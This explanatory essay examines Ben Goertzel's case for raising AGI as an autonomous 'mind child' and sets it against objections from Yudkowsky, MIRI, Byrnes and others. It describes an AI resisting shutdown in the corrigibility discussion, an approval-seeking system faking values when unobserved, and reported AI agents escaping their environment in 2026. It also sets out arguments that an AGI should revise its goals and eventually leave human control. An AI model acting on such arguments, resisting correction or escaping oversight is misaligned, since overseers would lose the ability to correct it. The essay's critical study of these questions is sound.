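# Ben Goertzel's Case for Raising AGI as a Free "Mind Child" Rather Than a Controlled Tool

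## What Goertzel means by a mind child

Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher and entrepreneur who has spent close to thirty years trying to build a machine with a mind. He thinks people should raise such a machine roughly as they raise a child, by giving it good values at the start, working alongside it while it learns, and letting it grow into something its makers did not plan. Much AI safety research instead aims to keep powerful systems under human control.

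Goertzel's "mind child" is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn and act across domains at least as broadly as a human. Goertzel helped spread the term. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, he took it up at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and contrasted it with "narrow AI", which is competent only within a particular domain. Goertzel expects AGI to lead fairly quickly to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, because an AGI could rewrite its own code and design better hardware for itself.

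Goertzel started his first company, Webmind, in the late 1990s. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) recalls planning to build AGI systems that would find patterns across the whole internet and feed information back into it, giving society something like a reflective mind of its own. OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, grew out of the code of his second company, Novamente. His current system, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that evolve.

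OpenCog also tied him to his main opponents. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), co-founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put up seed money for the project in 2008 together with Novamente. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute. In an October 2010 post, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also ran, he explains that he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. He wrote that post to reject what he calls the institute's "Scary Idea", that building AGI without something like a proof of safety will very probably end humanity. (Fifteen years later, in an essay of October 2025, Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, gives the title as Head of Research and moves it to the early 2000s. The 2010 account is nearer the events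 and more specific, so it is probably the better guide.)

His position comes down to five claims, which he has made at different times:

- Humans will soon share their part of the universe with powerful artificial minds. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, already thought this almost inevitable, unless humanity destroyed itself first.
- Such minds are worth creating for their own sake, whatever else they do for us (2010).
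- An AGI needs compassion among its top-level goals and then a good upbringing, as he told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026).
- It will outgrow its makers' intentions, and an attempt to hold it on fixed rails would fail (also 2026).
- People who want to remain human should be free to do so, but the survival of humanity does not outrank every other value (2010).

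The second and fifth claims seem hard to reconcile, but both come from a theory of value that Goertzel developed in the 2004 essay.

### Why he added choice to happiness and growth

In 2004 Goertzel wanted a standard for judging a world that humans no longer run. It had to be abstract enough to apply to minds quite unlike ours and definite enough to rule something out. He starts with Cosmic Hedonism, the principle of maximising the total happiness in the universe. But the best possible universe might then be a single unchanging wave of bliss, without thought or individuals. He calls this the problem of the "universal orgasm". To avoid it, he adds growth, which means increasing the amount and complexity of the patterns in the universe. Unchanging bliss produces no new patterns, so the resulting Principle of Joyous Growth excludes it.

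Goertzel thinks a universe that maximised only happiness and growth, as Joyous Growth requires, would probably not include the human race for long. Humans are far less happy than a mind could be and, in his view, fall short in other ways too, so there would be good reason to replace them. His Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth therefore aims to maximise choice as well, meaning that sentient beings decide their own destiny, even if they decide to be miserable or to stagnate. He links this principle to the catch-phrase "AI Buddha" and tentatively prefers it to an "AI Big Brother" that would keep humanity safe by ruling it.

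It is usually impossible to maximise three things at once, so in practice the principle means maximising a weighted sum, which could be written as *aH + bG + cC*, where *H* is happiness, *G* is growth and *C* is choice. If *c* is zero, the principle reduces to Joyous Growth, and humanity loses its protection. Goertzel does not make choice absolute either, because beings sometimes want incompatible things. In those cases, he would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall.

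That tie-break is uncomfortable because Goertzel brings in choice to protect beings who score badly on happiness and growth, then settles conflicts of choice by happiness and growth. Suppose a superintelligence and a village both want the same valley, and the superintelligence would get more joy and more new patterns out of it. The rule seems to give the valley to the superintelligence, because the villagers' wish to stay counts in the overall sum but not in settling the conflict.

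In the 2004 essay, Goertzel writes that reason can show how well an ethical system serves a principle, but that the choice of principle must rest on something nonrational, so he does not claim to prove any of this. In place of proof, he offers the idea of a "universal attractor", a pattern that tends to arise in many different complex systems from many different starting points. He suspects that the more convincing ethical principles are attractors of this kind. But he admits that there may be several such attractors and that they may contradict each other, which leaves the problem of choosing a principle largely unsolved.

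### The three values in the Manifesto

By 2010 the same three terms, with "joy" in place of "happiness", had become the core of what Goertzel calls Cosmism, a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the universe. *A Cosmist Manifesto* defines each term fairly precisely.

Goertzel defines growth as the creation of new patterns out of old ones, where a pattern is a representation of something as something simpler. He insists on continuity, meaning that old patterns should expand and improve. If a mind changes too abruptly, it vanishes and another takes its place, which is not growth. By this definition, an AI that discarded everything human and started afresh would produce many new patterns but little growth.

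Goertzel defines joy as the feeling of increasing unity, of things coming together. He takes the idea from Paulhan, a psychologist who wrote about a century earlier and described happiness as a feeling of increasing order. Because the feeling depends on the increase, a mind that stops growing stops feeling joy.

Choice is more complicated than joy or growth, and unlike them it requires separate minds. Goertzel doesn't believe in free will as people ordinarily picture it. He borrows a weaker notion, "natural autonomy", from Henrik Walter's *The Neurophilosophy of Free Will*. Roughly, an action is your own if you might have done otherwise in very similar circumstances, you can understand how you came to do it, and you identify with it on reflection. None of these conditions requires neurons, so an AGI could in principle meet them. Compassion, finally, is valuing joy, growth and choice beyond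 one's own self.

All this gives an AGI moral standing only if it has experiences. Goertzel is a panpsychist: he believes that everything has some form of awareness, even rocks, and that some things have much more of it than others. For him the question is how rich an AGI's awareness would be. In 2026 he told Shapira that it is worth arguing about whether a digital computer can be conscious or whether consciousness requires a quantum computer. Someone who thinks a digital AGI would feel nothing has no reason to care about its joy, and so no reason to accept a large part of the ethical case.

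### Why narrow AI would not be enough

In the Manifesto, Goertzel asks why we should build minds that will develop into something we can't understand, rather than stop at "narrow-AI servants". He grants that such servants could probably help us fairly well, though not quite as well as superhuman AIs, which he hopes would help to end disease, scarcity and even death. He answers that life is about more than oneself. In his view, helping other humans has value in itself, and so does helping these minds come into existence, because they will experience growth and joy beyond anything humans are capable of.

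The analogy between helping a neighbour and creating an AGI is weaker than it looks, because the neighbour already exists and would be worse off without the help. If nobody builds the AGI, no one misses out. Goertzel's theory does imply that adding a happy mind makes the world better, because it adds up joy and growth wherever they occur. But kindness to existing people doesn't establish that view, and plenty of kind people don't share it. People who reject it can still want AGI for its cures, but they would then have to show that narrow AI could not deliver enough of them.

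Goertzel does not object to narrow AI itself. In a chapter on work, he hopes that technology will shift labour to entities with "less and less intense sentience", and away from humans and any other richly conscious beings they may create. If this doesn't happen, he adds, we are probably handling the transition in some profoundly wrong way.

### The phrase "mind child"

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the phrase with his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In it he presents intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expects them eventually to take over from biological humans. In the Manifesto's chapters on AI, Goertzel writes of "AI offspring" and of teaching a young AI much as one teaches a human child. He uses "mind children" twice in the 2025 essay, the second time in its last sentence, where he says the most important work is to raise them well enough.

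The first of those two uses comes closest to a definition. In it, Goertzel answers the argument that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. He replies that people will make mind children rather than pick minds at random, and that these will start out with some version of human values and an "initial purpose of serving at least some humans". Based on this and the earlier texts, a mind child is an artificial mind that people regard as humanity's offspring, which inherits something from its makers and then develops on its own.

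A mind child differs from a servant largely because it may revise its "initial" purpose, while a servant's purpose stays as its master set it. A tool has little or no development of its own. "Equal partner" is a closer description, but it fits at most one stage, because the AI that Goertzel imagines in 2010 goes through the same stages as a growing child and then continues past the adult level. A mind child is also not a successor in Moravec's sense. Goertzel expects the vast majority of humans to turn themselves, quickly or slowly, into something more than human, but he wants the rest to still have a place.

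Goertzel says that richly conscious beings should not do the world's drudgery and that choice matters for every sentient being. It is easy to conclude from this that keeping an AGI in permanent service would wrong it, but that is an inference. Readers sometimes take him to be saying that a controlled AGI would be a slave, but neither the Manifesto's chapters on AI nor the 2025 essay uses the word that way. The book's discussion of democracy mentions slavery only in connection with ancient Greece.

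The language of slavery comes from the economist Robin Hanson. His *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) describes the fully "aligned" AI that safety advocates want as eternally enslaved or mind-controlled. Hanson counts AIs as literal descendants because they will carry human culture forward, however strange they become, while Goertzel puts much more weight on how we raise them.

### A world without humans

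Near the end of the Manifesto, under the heading "Does Cosmism Advocate Human Extinction?", Goertzel poses a choice between a static, depressing, fascist society dominated by humans and a joyful, growing, free world without humans. He says the Cosmist answer is "obviously" the second. In his view, humans matter as sentient beings and as complex systems of patterns, but they are not uniquely important, and if their persistence violently contradicted broader values, those values would take priority.

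He then softens this position considerably. He says that forcibly abolishing humans would strongly violate choice, and that Cosmism does not favour forcing anyone to become more than human. He thinks the dilemma is extremely unlikely to arise, mainly because humans will be too weak, compared with the minds they create, to do much damage to anyone else's joy or freedom. When asked whether he would stop work if he knew that AI would directly harm a massive number of people, he answered that a path to AGI which required massive destruction would probably be a poor one, and that a better one could be found. In the post that IEET ran the same year, he says he does not want the human race wiped out and would like it to continue for those who want to stay in it.

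There is no reason to doubt that he means this, but the example is an easy one because the human world in it is horrible. Many people who care deeply about humanity might hesitate before choosing permanent fascism. A harder case would compare a decent, fairly happy human world with a far more joyful one without us. Joy and growth both favour the second world and only choice favours the first, so the answer depends on the weight *c* from the 2004 principle. The argument from weakness doesn't help much here either. Humans' weakness gives a superintelligence less reason to remove them for getting in its way, but it also means they couldn't stop a superintelligence that had some other reason to remove them.

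Goertzel does not guarantee that humans will fare well after superintelligence arrives. His gut feeling in 2010 was that any lasting assurance of human well-being would be "bloody hard to come by". He thought it more feasible to come close to guaranteeing a peaceful "controlled ascent" for people who want to increase their powers gradually, but that assurance would not cover people who remain human.

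## Raising an AGI: how it would acquire its values

Since Goertzel does not think anyone can guarantee how a superintelligence will behave, he tries to improve the odds. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubt that anyone can build a provably "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI whose goals benefit humans and stay that way. They would settle for an AGI that is "significantly more likely than not" to be friendly. They suggest nine measures and admit that they cannot estimate how much these would help:

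1. Build an AGI that can acquire every kind of ethical knowledge humans have.
2. Teach it ethics through plenty of interaction, at a level that suits its stage of development.
3. Give it a stable hierarchy of goals.
4. Keep its early self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Tie it closely to the "global brain", the worldwide network of people, computers and information.
6. Help people with very different views to reach a consensus on values.
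7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together, at a measured pace.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

The last item looks odd in a list of safety measures. Goertzel and Pitt reason that an early start leaves more time to work out the ethics, because the same ideas lead to slower progress on slower computers. Their argument was based on conditions in 2012, and it weakens as hardware and software tools improve.

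### A mind that can learn ethics

In Goertzel and Pitt's approach, the AGI needs a suitable architecture before it is taught, meaning the overall design of its memory, reasoning and motivation. They list six types of memory and match each with an ethical ability and a form of communication that a teacher can use.

| Memory | What it adds to ethics | How a teacher can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic (past events) | Judging a situation by similar ones in the past | Evoking or acting out scenes |
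| Sensorimotor (perception and movement) | Feeling what others feel by mirroring them | Showing something that produces a similar experience |
| Declarative (facts and statements) | Reasoned judgement | Explaining in words |
| Procedural (skills) | Habits of doing right, even without knowing why | Demonstrating an action to copy |
| Attentional (what to notice) | Noticing when an ethical question arises | Pointing |
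| Intentional (goals) | Managing one's own goals, such as deciding when an end justifies the means | Making one's own goal clear |

A system with only declarative memory might recite a moral rule perfectly and never notice that the moment had come to apply it.

Goertzel and Pitt would not model an AGI's motivation on that of humans. They trace human empathy to things like touch between parent and infant, which a robot lacks, so human motives might not work the same way in a robot body. People also tend to abuse great power. Goertzel and Pitt therefore recommend giving the AGI a few explicit "top goals", from which it derives its own subgoals. They concede that other processes inside the AGI could still keep it from pursuing those goals. The OpenCog game characters they were working on had much more modest goals, such as keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, and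 they had not chosen these goals to promote friendliness.

### The body, the teacher and the stages

In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* (2007), Bugaj and Goertzel argue that an AGI would need a body to learn ethics because moral rules are of little use without a sense of context. The rule "I will not harm humans" doesn't settle what a robot should do when one human attacks another. More elaborate versions run into new exceptions, and some are open to abuse, since the perpetrators of genocides have claimed to be protecting humanity. People learn to handle such cases through shared experience, so Bugaj and Goertzel want a young AGI to grow up in situations that it and its teachers perceive in roughly the same way.

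The AGI would have a robot body or a character in a virtual world. Goertzel and Pitt planned for human players to teach OpenCog characters in a shared game world, where the characters could also watch how people treated each other. At first, teachers would repeat the lessons in every game world and every robot body. With enough varied experience, the AGI could work out what the lessons had in common.

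Bugaj and Goertzel expect early AGIs to learn largely by imitation, which makes the teacher's own conduct part of the lesson. An AGI that watches people break their own rules may learn hypocrisy. They propose five imperatives for humans and AGIs alike:

- **Imitability:** act in a way you would want others to copy in a comparable situation.
- **Comprehensibility:** act so that others can understand your principles.
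- **Experiential groundedness:** do not expect an agent to follow a principle unless it has seen or lived through many examples of it.
- **The categorical imperative:** act on principles that you would be happy to see as universal laws, an idea they take from Kant.
- **Logical coherence:** hold principles that fit together.

These can conflict. A parent who acted only on principles that a two-year-old could understand would be a bad parent. Bugaj and Goertzel give them no fixed weights because they think the right balance depends on the context.

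In 2008 the two presented a theory of ethical stages at an AGI-08 conference workshop. It combines Lawrence Kohlberg's work on how people reason about justice with Carol Gilligan's on empathy and relationships. Goertzel and Pitt reprint its stages. A pre-ethical mind feels empathy only inconsistently. At the conventional stage, it understands fairness and the Golden Rule, and it empathises most reliably with those like itself. A mature mind uses reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar people and situations. An enlightened mind gives up moral certainty, feels compassion for all sentient beings and is willing to revise even its deepest beliefs.

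Goertzel and Pitt think an AGI's lessons have to suit its stage of development. In their view, it would be pointless to lecture an AGI on the nature of justice before it had learned to share, because it would have no experience to connect the words with.

### Learning not to take a toy

Suppose an artificial toddler in a virtual playroom wants a red truck that a girl called Mia is playing with. It grabs the truck, and Mia cries.

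Suppose a toddler AGI grabs Mia's red truck, and the teacher frowns and gives it back. In Goertzel and Pitt's design, the AGI starts out wanting its teacher's approval, so the frown discourages it from grabbing. But the AGI might conclude only that it should leave Mia's truck alone, or red things, or anything at all while the teacher is watching, since each of these lessons fits what happened.

Later the teacher wants a crayon that Mia is using, asks for it and waits. By copying this, the toddler learns what to do instead of grabbing. If its architecture includes some form of mirroring, Mia's tears may also remind it of times it lost something. But imitation has risks, because the toddler could also learn to snatch from a teacher who snatches the truck back.

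The teacher also explains that Mia was still playing with the truck and was sad to lose it. This identifies the fact that matters, which the frown and the example didn't make clear. The explanation only helps if the toddler has already seen a few toys change hands and can connect the words with what it saw.

To find out whether the toddler has understood, the teacher needs cases where the rule and the reason for it lead to different behaviour. If nobody is using the truck, the toddler can take it. If Mia has picked up a sharp pair of scissors, it should take them away or fetch an adult, although "never take things from Mia" forbids taking them. It should also wait its turn on the swing, though nobody owns it. The hardest case is when the teacher leaves the room and the toddler badly wants the truck. A toddler that behaves well with children like itself has roughly reached the conventional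 stage. Recognising that a child who never cries can still mind losing a toy would be closer to maturity.

Even a perfect record on these tests would not settle the matter, because a toddler that cared only about approval would also pass them all if it suspected that the teacher might find out.

### More freedom as it matures

Bugaj and Goertzel think that taking away an AGI's freedom, including its freedom to modify itself, is one of the worst wrongs that could be done to it. They call Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must obey humans "tantamount to a call for robot slavery", which is stronger language than Goertzel uses in the Manifesto. But they think only an irresponsible team would release an AGI without first experimenting with its ethical training in an "intelligence-capped form", in which hardware or software limits its intelligence.

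The restriction is there in case of a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which would leave no time for further lessons. Bugaj and Goertzel expect a superintelligence to reason its way out of a simple "be nice" goal or a list of prohibitions. They think it would be more likely to keep principles that it found convincing and that matched its experience.

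Once an AGI starts to improve itself, Goertzel and Pitt want it to have a built-in motive to consult humans and other AGIs about the changes. They also want it to live among AGIs with similar ethics and roughly equal power that could correct it if it went wrong. This would work better if the AGIs could inspect each other's minds. They admit that such a community would not protect against a member that changed its ethics during a hard takeoff.

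Wider society would also help raise the AGI. Many people could train it at once through virtual worlds, and online discussions could help shape its top goals. Goertzel and Pitt want those goals to be a "blend" of people's views rather than an average. Opponents reach a blend by working through possible futures together in detail until each side finds enough of its own view in the result. Goertzel and Pitt base this on a method that negotiators used in South Africa at the end of apartheid.

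Neither the 2007 nor the 2012 paper gives a test for when to lift the cap on intelligence. The ethical stages might provide one, since a team could wait until its AGI reached maturity. But the team would have to judge its maturity from behaviour, and would face the same problem as the toddler's teacher.

### Having values or faking them

Goertzel proposed an answer to that problem in a 2015 essay that IEET ran. He then published it as a paper, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), and its abstract summarises the answer in two theses.

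The **Value Learning Thesis** is about a system whose intelligence grows from below human level to human level. Goertzel thinks such a system will very likely come to act on human values if people teach it those values fairly consistently, through real interactions, and if it has little computing power to spare beyond what it needs to carry out their requests. He argues that human values are so complicated that faking them would be harder than having them, just as a web of lies is hard to keep up. He adds that people who live in a foreign culture very often end up adopting it sincerely.

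This argument works best against a system that practices elaborate deception. Perhaps a more likely failure is a system that hides nothing and has simply learned to do whatever its teachers approve of. Such a system needs a model of human values to predict their approval, but a system that sincerely holds those values needs a model too, and it is not obvious that sincerity takes less computing power. The two systems would behave differently only when the teachers' approval conflicted with those values.

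In the **Value Evolution Thesis**, Goertzel considers an AGI with human-like values that begins to improve itself. He assumes that it studies each change in advance, reverses the bad ones, and accepts "substrate independence", the idea that a mind depends mainly on its patterns and not on the material that carries them. Under these assumptions, he expects the range of minds it might become to closely resemble the range that humans with the same values might become if they upgraded their own brains with similar care.

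Goertzel does not expect today's values to survive this process. Many small changes, each acceptable to the mind that makes it, could add up to something we would find bizarre or outrageous. This does not worry him, because he expects human values to change radically even without AGI. This reasoning is less comforting to someone who does not want humans to change that much either.

In the 2015 essay, Goertzel says that both theses are vague and only very weakly justified. In the 2016 abstract, he still regards them as unproven but calls them more solid than the rival theses of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who fears that a superintelligence might pursue almost any goal.

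*Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015) lists possible top goals for an advanced OpenCog, including joy, growth, choice, human fulfilment, continuity and self-preservation. Goertzel would state most of them in ordinary language, rather than as a formal goal to be pursued to the letter, and tell the AGI not to obsess over the wording. The goals are "initial seeds", and the AGI would learn what they mean by doing many kinds of things with people. He would also let it change them, because he thinks an advanced mind stuck with the goals of its primitive makers might develop a contorted psychology, as humans have with their evolved drives for sex and status.

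Goertzel doesn't expect such an AGI to copy its teachers exactly. He thinks it would remove their inconsistencies, such as caring far more about a starving child in front of them than about one on the other side of the world. But parents are also partial when they care most about their own child, and many people would not want an AGI to treat that as an error. Goertzel admits that the proposed goals closely match his own values. In a 2002 essay, he had already said that by a "positive" force in the universe he meant one in line with his own value system.

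### What the Sophia sessions tested

In the Loving AI project, researchers programmed Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics, to treat people lovingly and lead them through meditation exercises. *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) reports a pilot study in Hong Kong with 10 participants. Each spent 10 to 15 minutes with Sophia, wore a heart monitor, and filled in questionnaires before and after. On average, they reported a better mood and more loving feelings, especially towards robots, and their heart rates fell. The study had no matched control group, and the team calls the results inconclusive.

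One participant described a transcendent experience. During his session, a glitch had stopped Sophia from giving instructions for about eight minutes, and it sat opposite him with its eyes closed, copying his facial expressions. A team member suspected that the experience might have been less profound without the malfunction.

Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues describe two larger experiments in *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare* (2018). The first, with 26 people, took place in Hong Kong at about the same time as the pilot and may include its participants. Loving feelings and mood both improved significantly. In the second experiment, 35 people talked for about 25 minutes to Sophia, to an on-screen version of it, or to its voice alone. Loving feelings rose again overall, but the improvement in mood was not significant.

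The voice alone had little or no effect on loving feelings. Mossbridge and colleagues take this as a sign that the technology caused the effects, rather than participants' wish to please. However, the groups were small, and a significant change in one group alongside a non-significant change in another does not show that the groups differ. No group did the same exercises with a human guide, so it is unclear whether the robot added anything.

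The sessions suggest that many people can feel accepted by a robot, but they provide no evidence that a machine can learn to care. Rules selected Sophia's words and facial expressions from a prepared stock, and nobody tried to teach it values or measured whether it had any. Goertzel remarks that the robot can give people the experience of "being seen" even when it doesn't fully understand them. If anything, the results should make a teacher more cautious about treating a feeling that an AGI cares as evidence that it does.

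### Does upbringing work without a human brain?

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a good upbringing works on children because evolution has built them to respond to it. In 2008 he called the mistake of ignoring this the "detached lever fallacy", after a science-fiction story. A captain boards an alien ship that can pass through solid objects, pries off the lever that controls this power, and installs it on his own ship. In the story his ship gains the same power, which is absurd, because the machinery the lever controlled is still on the alien ship. Yudkowsky thinks that kind but firm parenting is like the lever, and that the machinery it controls is in the child's brain.

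Yudkowsky uses an analogy from biology to support this. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it must also detect the cold and react to it. Similarly, he argues, an AI that becomes kind if people raise it kindly would be harder to program than one that is kind regardless. An AI that wants only to make paperclips would still want that after a loving childhood. He accepts that an AI's upbringing can affect it, but says that its design determines how. In a later exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, he adds that several things would go wrong at once, and that having one or even three of them go as they do in children would not save us.

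According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals and rewards that guide the learning. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of a series on brain-like AGI that he revised in 2025, Byrnes places human social instincts in the steering subsystem. In another part, *Two paths forward*, he calls it tempting but mistaken to think that raising an AGI in a loving family is enough to make it safe.

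Byrnes is closer to Goertzel than Yudkowsky is, because he hopes human-like social drives could be a starting point for safe AGI. But he says in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that nobody yet knows what code would produce good prosocial motives.

Viteri puts more weight on upbringing, arguing in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and training procedure matter more than the hardware and architecture. One commenter replied that a rock raised in a loving family just sits there, and that experience trains an AI only if someone specifies how to turn events into rewards or penalties. But Viteri counts the training procedure as part of nurture, which could include much of what Byrnes would build into the steering subsystem, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

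Goertzel replies that an AGI's values would depend on its architecture as well as its teaching. Architecture is the first of the nine ways, and the 2015 essay allows that the Value Learning Thesis may be truer of some architectures than of others. He suspects that it holds best for those with something like mirror neurons, the brain cells that respond both when we act and when we see someone else act. He thinks a mind that used the same mechanisms to understand others as to run itself would find it easier to share their values than to fake them.

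That answers the crudest version of the objection, but Goertzel still has to build the machinery. Goertzel and Pitt sketch a component that would detect another agent's emotional state and bring it to OpenCog's attention. But OpenCog could notice that Mia is sad without caring, as a skilled bully does. In their design, the concern would have to come from the system's goals, such as pleasing the teacher or making humans happy. The programmers would then have to get those goals right before the upbringing began, or at least close enough for the lessons to improve them.

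Teaching would still be useful despite Yudkowsky's objection. Even if programmers could give an AI unconditional kindness, it would still have to learn that Mia minds losing her truck and that an abandoned toy is free to take. A fairer test of Goertzel's idea than the Sophia sessions would be to give the same lessons to two systems that differ only in the mirroring component, then compare how they act when kindness earns no approval.

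## Autonomy or control: the arguments against keeping an AGI as a tool

A team that raised an AGI well would still have to decide whether to give up control of it. Goertzel thinks the team eventually should, for both moral and practical reasons. But "control" can mean at least four different things, and he doesn't reject all of them.

| Kind of control | Goertzel | Yudkowsky and MIRI |
|---|---|---|
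| Confining or coercing a mind that wants something else | Accepts a temporary cap on intelligence, rejects lasting restraint | Expect a superintelligence to escape, so do not rely on it |
| Designing its goals | Wants good starting goals that it may later revise | Want goals that stay beneficial as it improves itself |
| Making it corrigible | Accepts correction while it is young | Have asked for it and worked on the theory |
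| Not building it | Rejects a ban, though he has proposed a long delay | Now call for an international halt |

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let its makers correct it, change its goals or shut it down. In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues show why this is hard to build, but they don't fully solve the problem. Suppose an AI expects 10 units of value from carrying on and none from shutting down. It then has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the off switch. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, it has a reason to get the switch pressed. Its makers could add a bonus that makes both outcomes worth exactly 10, so that it doesn't care either way. But then it has no reason to keep the switch working, or to give a switch to any new AI it builds.

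Unlike a prisoner, a corrigible AI would have no wish to resist. Yudkowsky had already rejected an adversarial stance towards the AI in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), where he hoped to build a mind that wanted to be kind. "Enslavement" therefore describes his aim poorly. The word fits Asimov's law of obedience better, at least if the robot would rather do something else.

Goertzel's main objection to Yudkowsky's approach in 2004 was that it would not last. He thought that "obey your human masters", or even a rich human notion of kindness, was too specific to survive an AI's repeated rewriting of itself. He thought abstract principles such as joy, growth and choice were more likely to survive, but he called this an intuition and wanted to test it on simple self-modifying systems. He did not object to altering a young mind directly, and wrote that its teachers should spend a good part of their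 time studying and modifying the "baby" AI's "brain".

### The ethical argument

Goertzel's writings suggest an argument with three premises:

1. An AGI will be a mind with experiences and a will of its own.
2. Choice matters for every such mind.
3. Tight, lasting control would deny it that choice.

If all three are true, permanent control would wrong the AGI unless a more important consideration justified it. The exception is needed because Goertzel doesn't treat choice as absolute.

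Premise 1 is the easiest to doubt, since there is no agreed test for machine consciousness. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* describes a more modest test, which must return 1 for every process that is a person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else. A 0 would prove that a program is not a person, while a 1 would leave the question open. Nobody has such a test either. Goertzel's panpsychism implies that an AGI would have some awareness, but not how much.

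One response is to deliberately make premise 1 false. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that robots should be servants that people own, and that we should avoid building robots to which we would owe anything. These servants would not be persons, so she is not proposing to enslave persons, despite the title.

Yudkowsky gives similar advice about the first superintelligence. In "Can't Unbirth a Child", which MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Can't Unbirth a Child*, dates to 28 December 2008, he recommends avoiding irreversible acts, including creating a sentient being. He imagines trillions of sentient AIs that are peaceful, pay their way, and care enormously about making giant cheesecakes, and that ask for the vote. If humans refuse, humans become an aristocracy ruling over people no less real than themselves, and if they agree, most of the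 galaxy becomes cheesecake. He would avoid the dilemma by not creating such beings until someone understands the consequences. A summary of a companion post, *[SEQ RERUN] Nonsentient Optimizers*, adds that anyone who creates a new kind of person must make sure its life is worth living.

This is a serious problem for Goertzel because his own premises about choice become a reason to wait. The stronger the case that an AGI would have rights, the more careful people should be about making one. He can reply that waiting has a downside, since he thinks there is value in bringing joyful minds into existence. He might also doubt that Bryson's option is possible. If rich awareness comes with general intelligence, a sufficiently capable servant would be a person whatever its makers intended. Neither side can currently show whether general intelligence brings such awareness.

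Premise 2 is more widely accepted, but it also applies to humans. A parent who locks the front door limits a toddler's choices and is usually right to. If an AGI's freedom put billions of people's choices at risk, premise 2 would support restraint too, at least until the risk had passed.

The trouble with premise 3 is that an AGI might want to serve. An AGI that was content to serve could pass every part of the "natural autonomy" test that Goertzel borrowed from Walter, and by that standard its makers would not have taken away its choice.

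In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his co-author Mara Garza consider a conscious probe designed to be delighted to fly into the sun and die. They argue that its delight doesn't make this acceptable, because a being with human-like moral standing should be able to appreciate its own worth and question the values it was given. This supports Goertzel's demand that a mind child be free to revise its purpose. It also applies to his own plan to start an AGI off with a purpose of serving at least some humans, so it would matter a good deal how free the AGI really was to drop that purpose.

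### The strategic argument

The practical case does not depend on AGIs having feelings. It has three premises: restraints will not contain a mind far smarter than its keepers, a controlled AGI serves whoever controls it, and restricting AGI development leaves it to an elite or to unscrupulous people.

MIRI largely agrees that restraints would fail, but concludes that nobody should build such an AI. Recent experience gives both sides some support. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment in August 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its frontier work. These agents were well short of superintelligence. Still, the fact that restraints can fail is a weak argument for having none, particularly while the AI is young enough for Goertzel himself to want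 some.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, a 2026 post, Goertzel warns of the danger from whoever controls an AI, which can be "aligned" with a company or a country and still be bad for everyone else. He gives the example of a model that its developer has trained to favour defence over attack. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can train that preference away, and the customer, who might be a military, decides what to use the model for.

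These two premises are in some tension, because an AGI that nobody can control can't be a reliable instrument for a dictator. They fit together only if control works on roughly human-level systems and fails later. That seems a reasonable reading, but then the worry about dictators is a reason to spread control among more people during the earlier period, not yet a reason to give the AGI autonomy.

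As for restriction, Goertzel warned in 2025 that fear would either push development underground or lead to rules that favour a small elite. The historian Michael Bess shares some of this pessimism but still favours restraint. In *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020), he argues that humanity should hold off on AGI until it is reliably stable and obedient. He doubts that humanity will wait, because AGI would give its makers immense power and arms races are hard to resist.

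### Does decentralisation make an AGI safer?

Goertzel's alternative is an AGI that runs on many people's computers and has no single owner. He compares it to open-source software, which is often safer because many people can find and fix its flaws. In the 2026 post he makes the case depend on seven conditions, which he calls "hinges":

- whether AGI needs giant data centres that governments can watch
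- whether people can see what it is doing
- how suddenly it improves
- whether someone can copy it and run the copy alone
- whether the network stays ahead of such copies
- whether AI helps attackers more than defenders
- whether those in charge are well-meaning and competent

He argues that Hyperon does well on all of these. People can read much of its reasoning, and it would run on ordinary machines coordinated through a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain.

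The weakest step in Goertzel's argument is his claim that governments could never enforce a pause because AGI will not need huge data centres. This is true only if something like Hyperon works, and making it work is still the aim of his project. If AGI does need huge data centres, governments could inspect them. If Hyperon succeeds, Goertzel will have helped to remove that option, so he can't treat its absence simply as a fact to which everyone must adapt.

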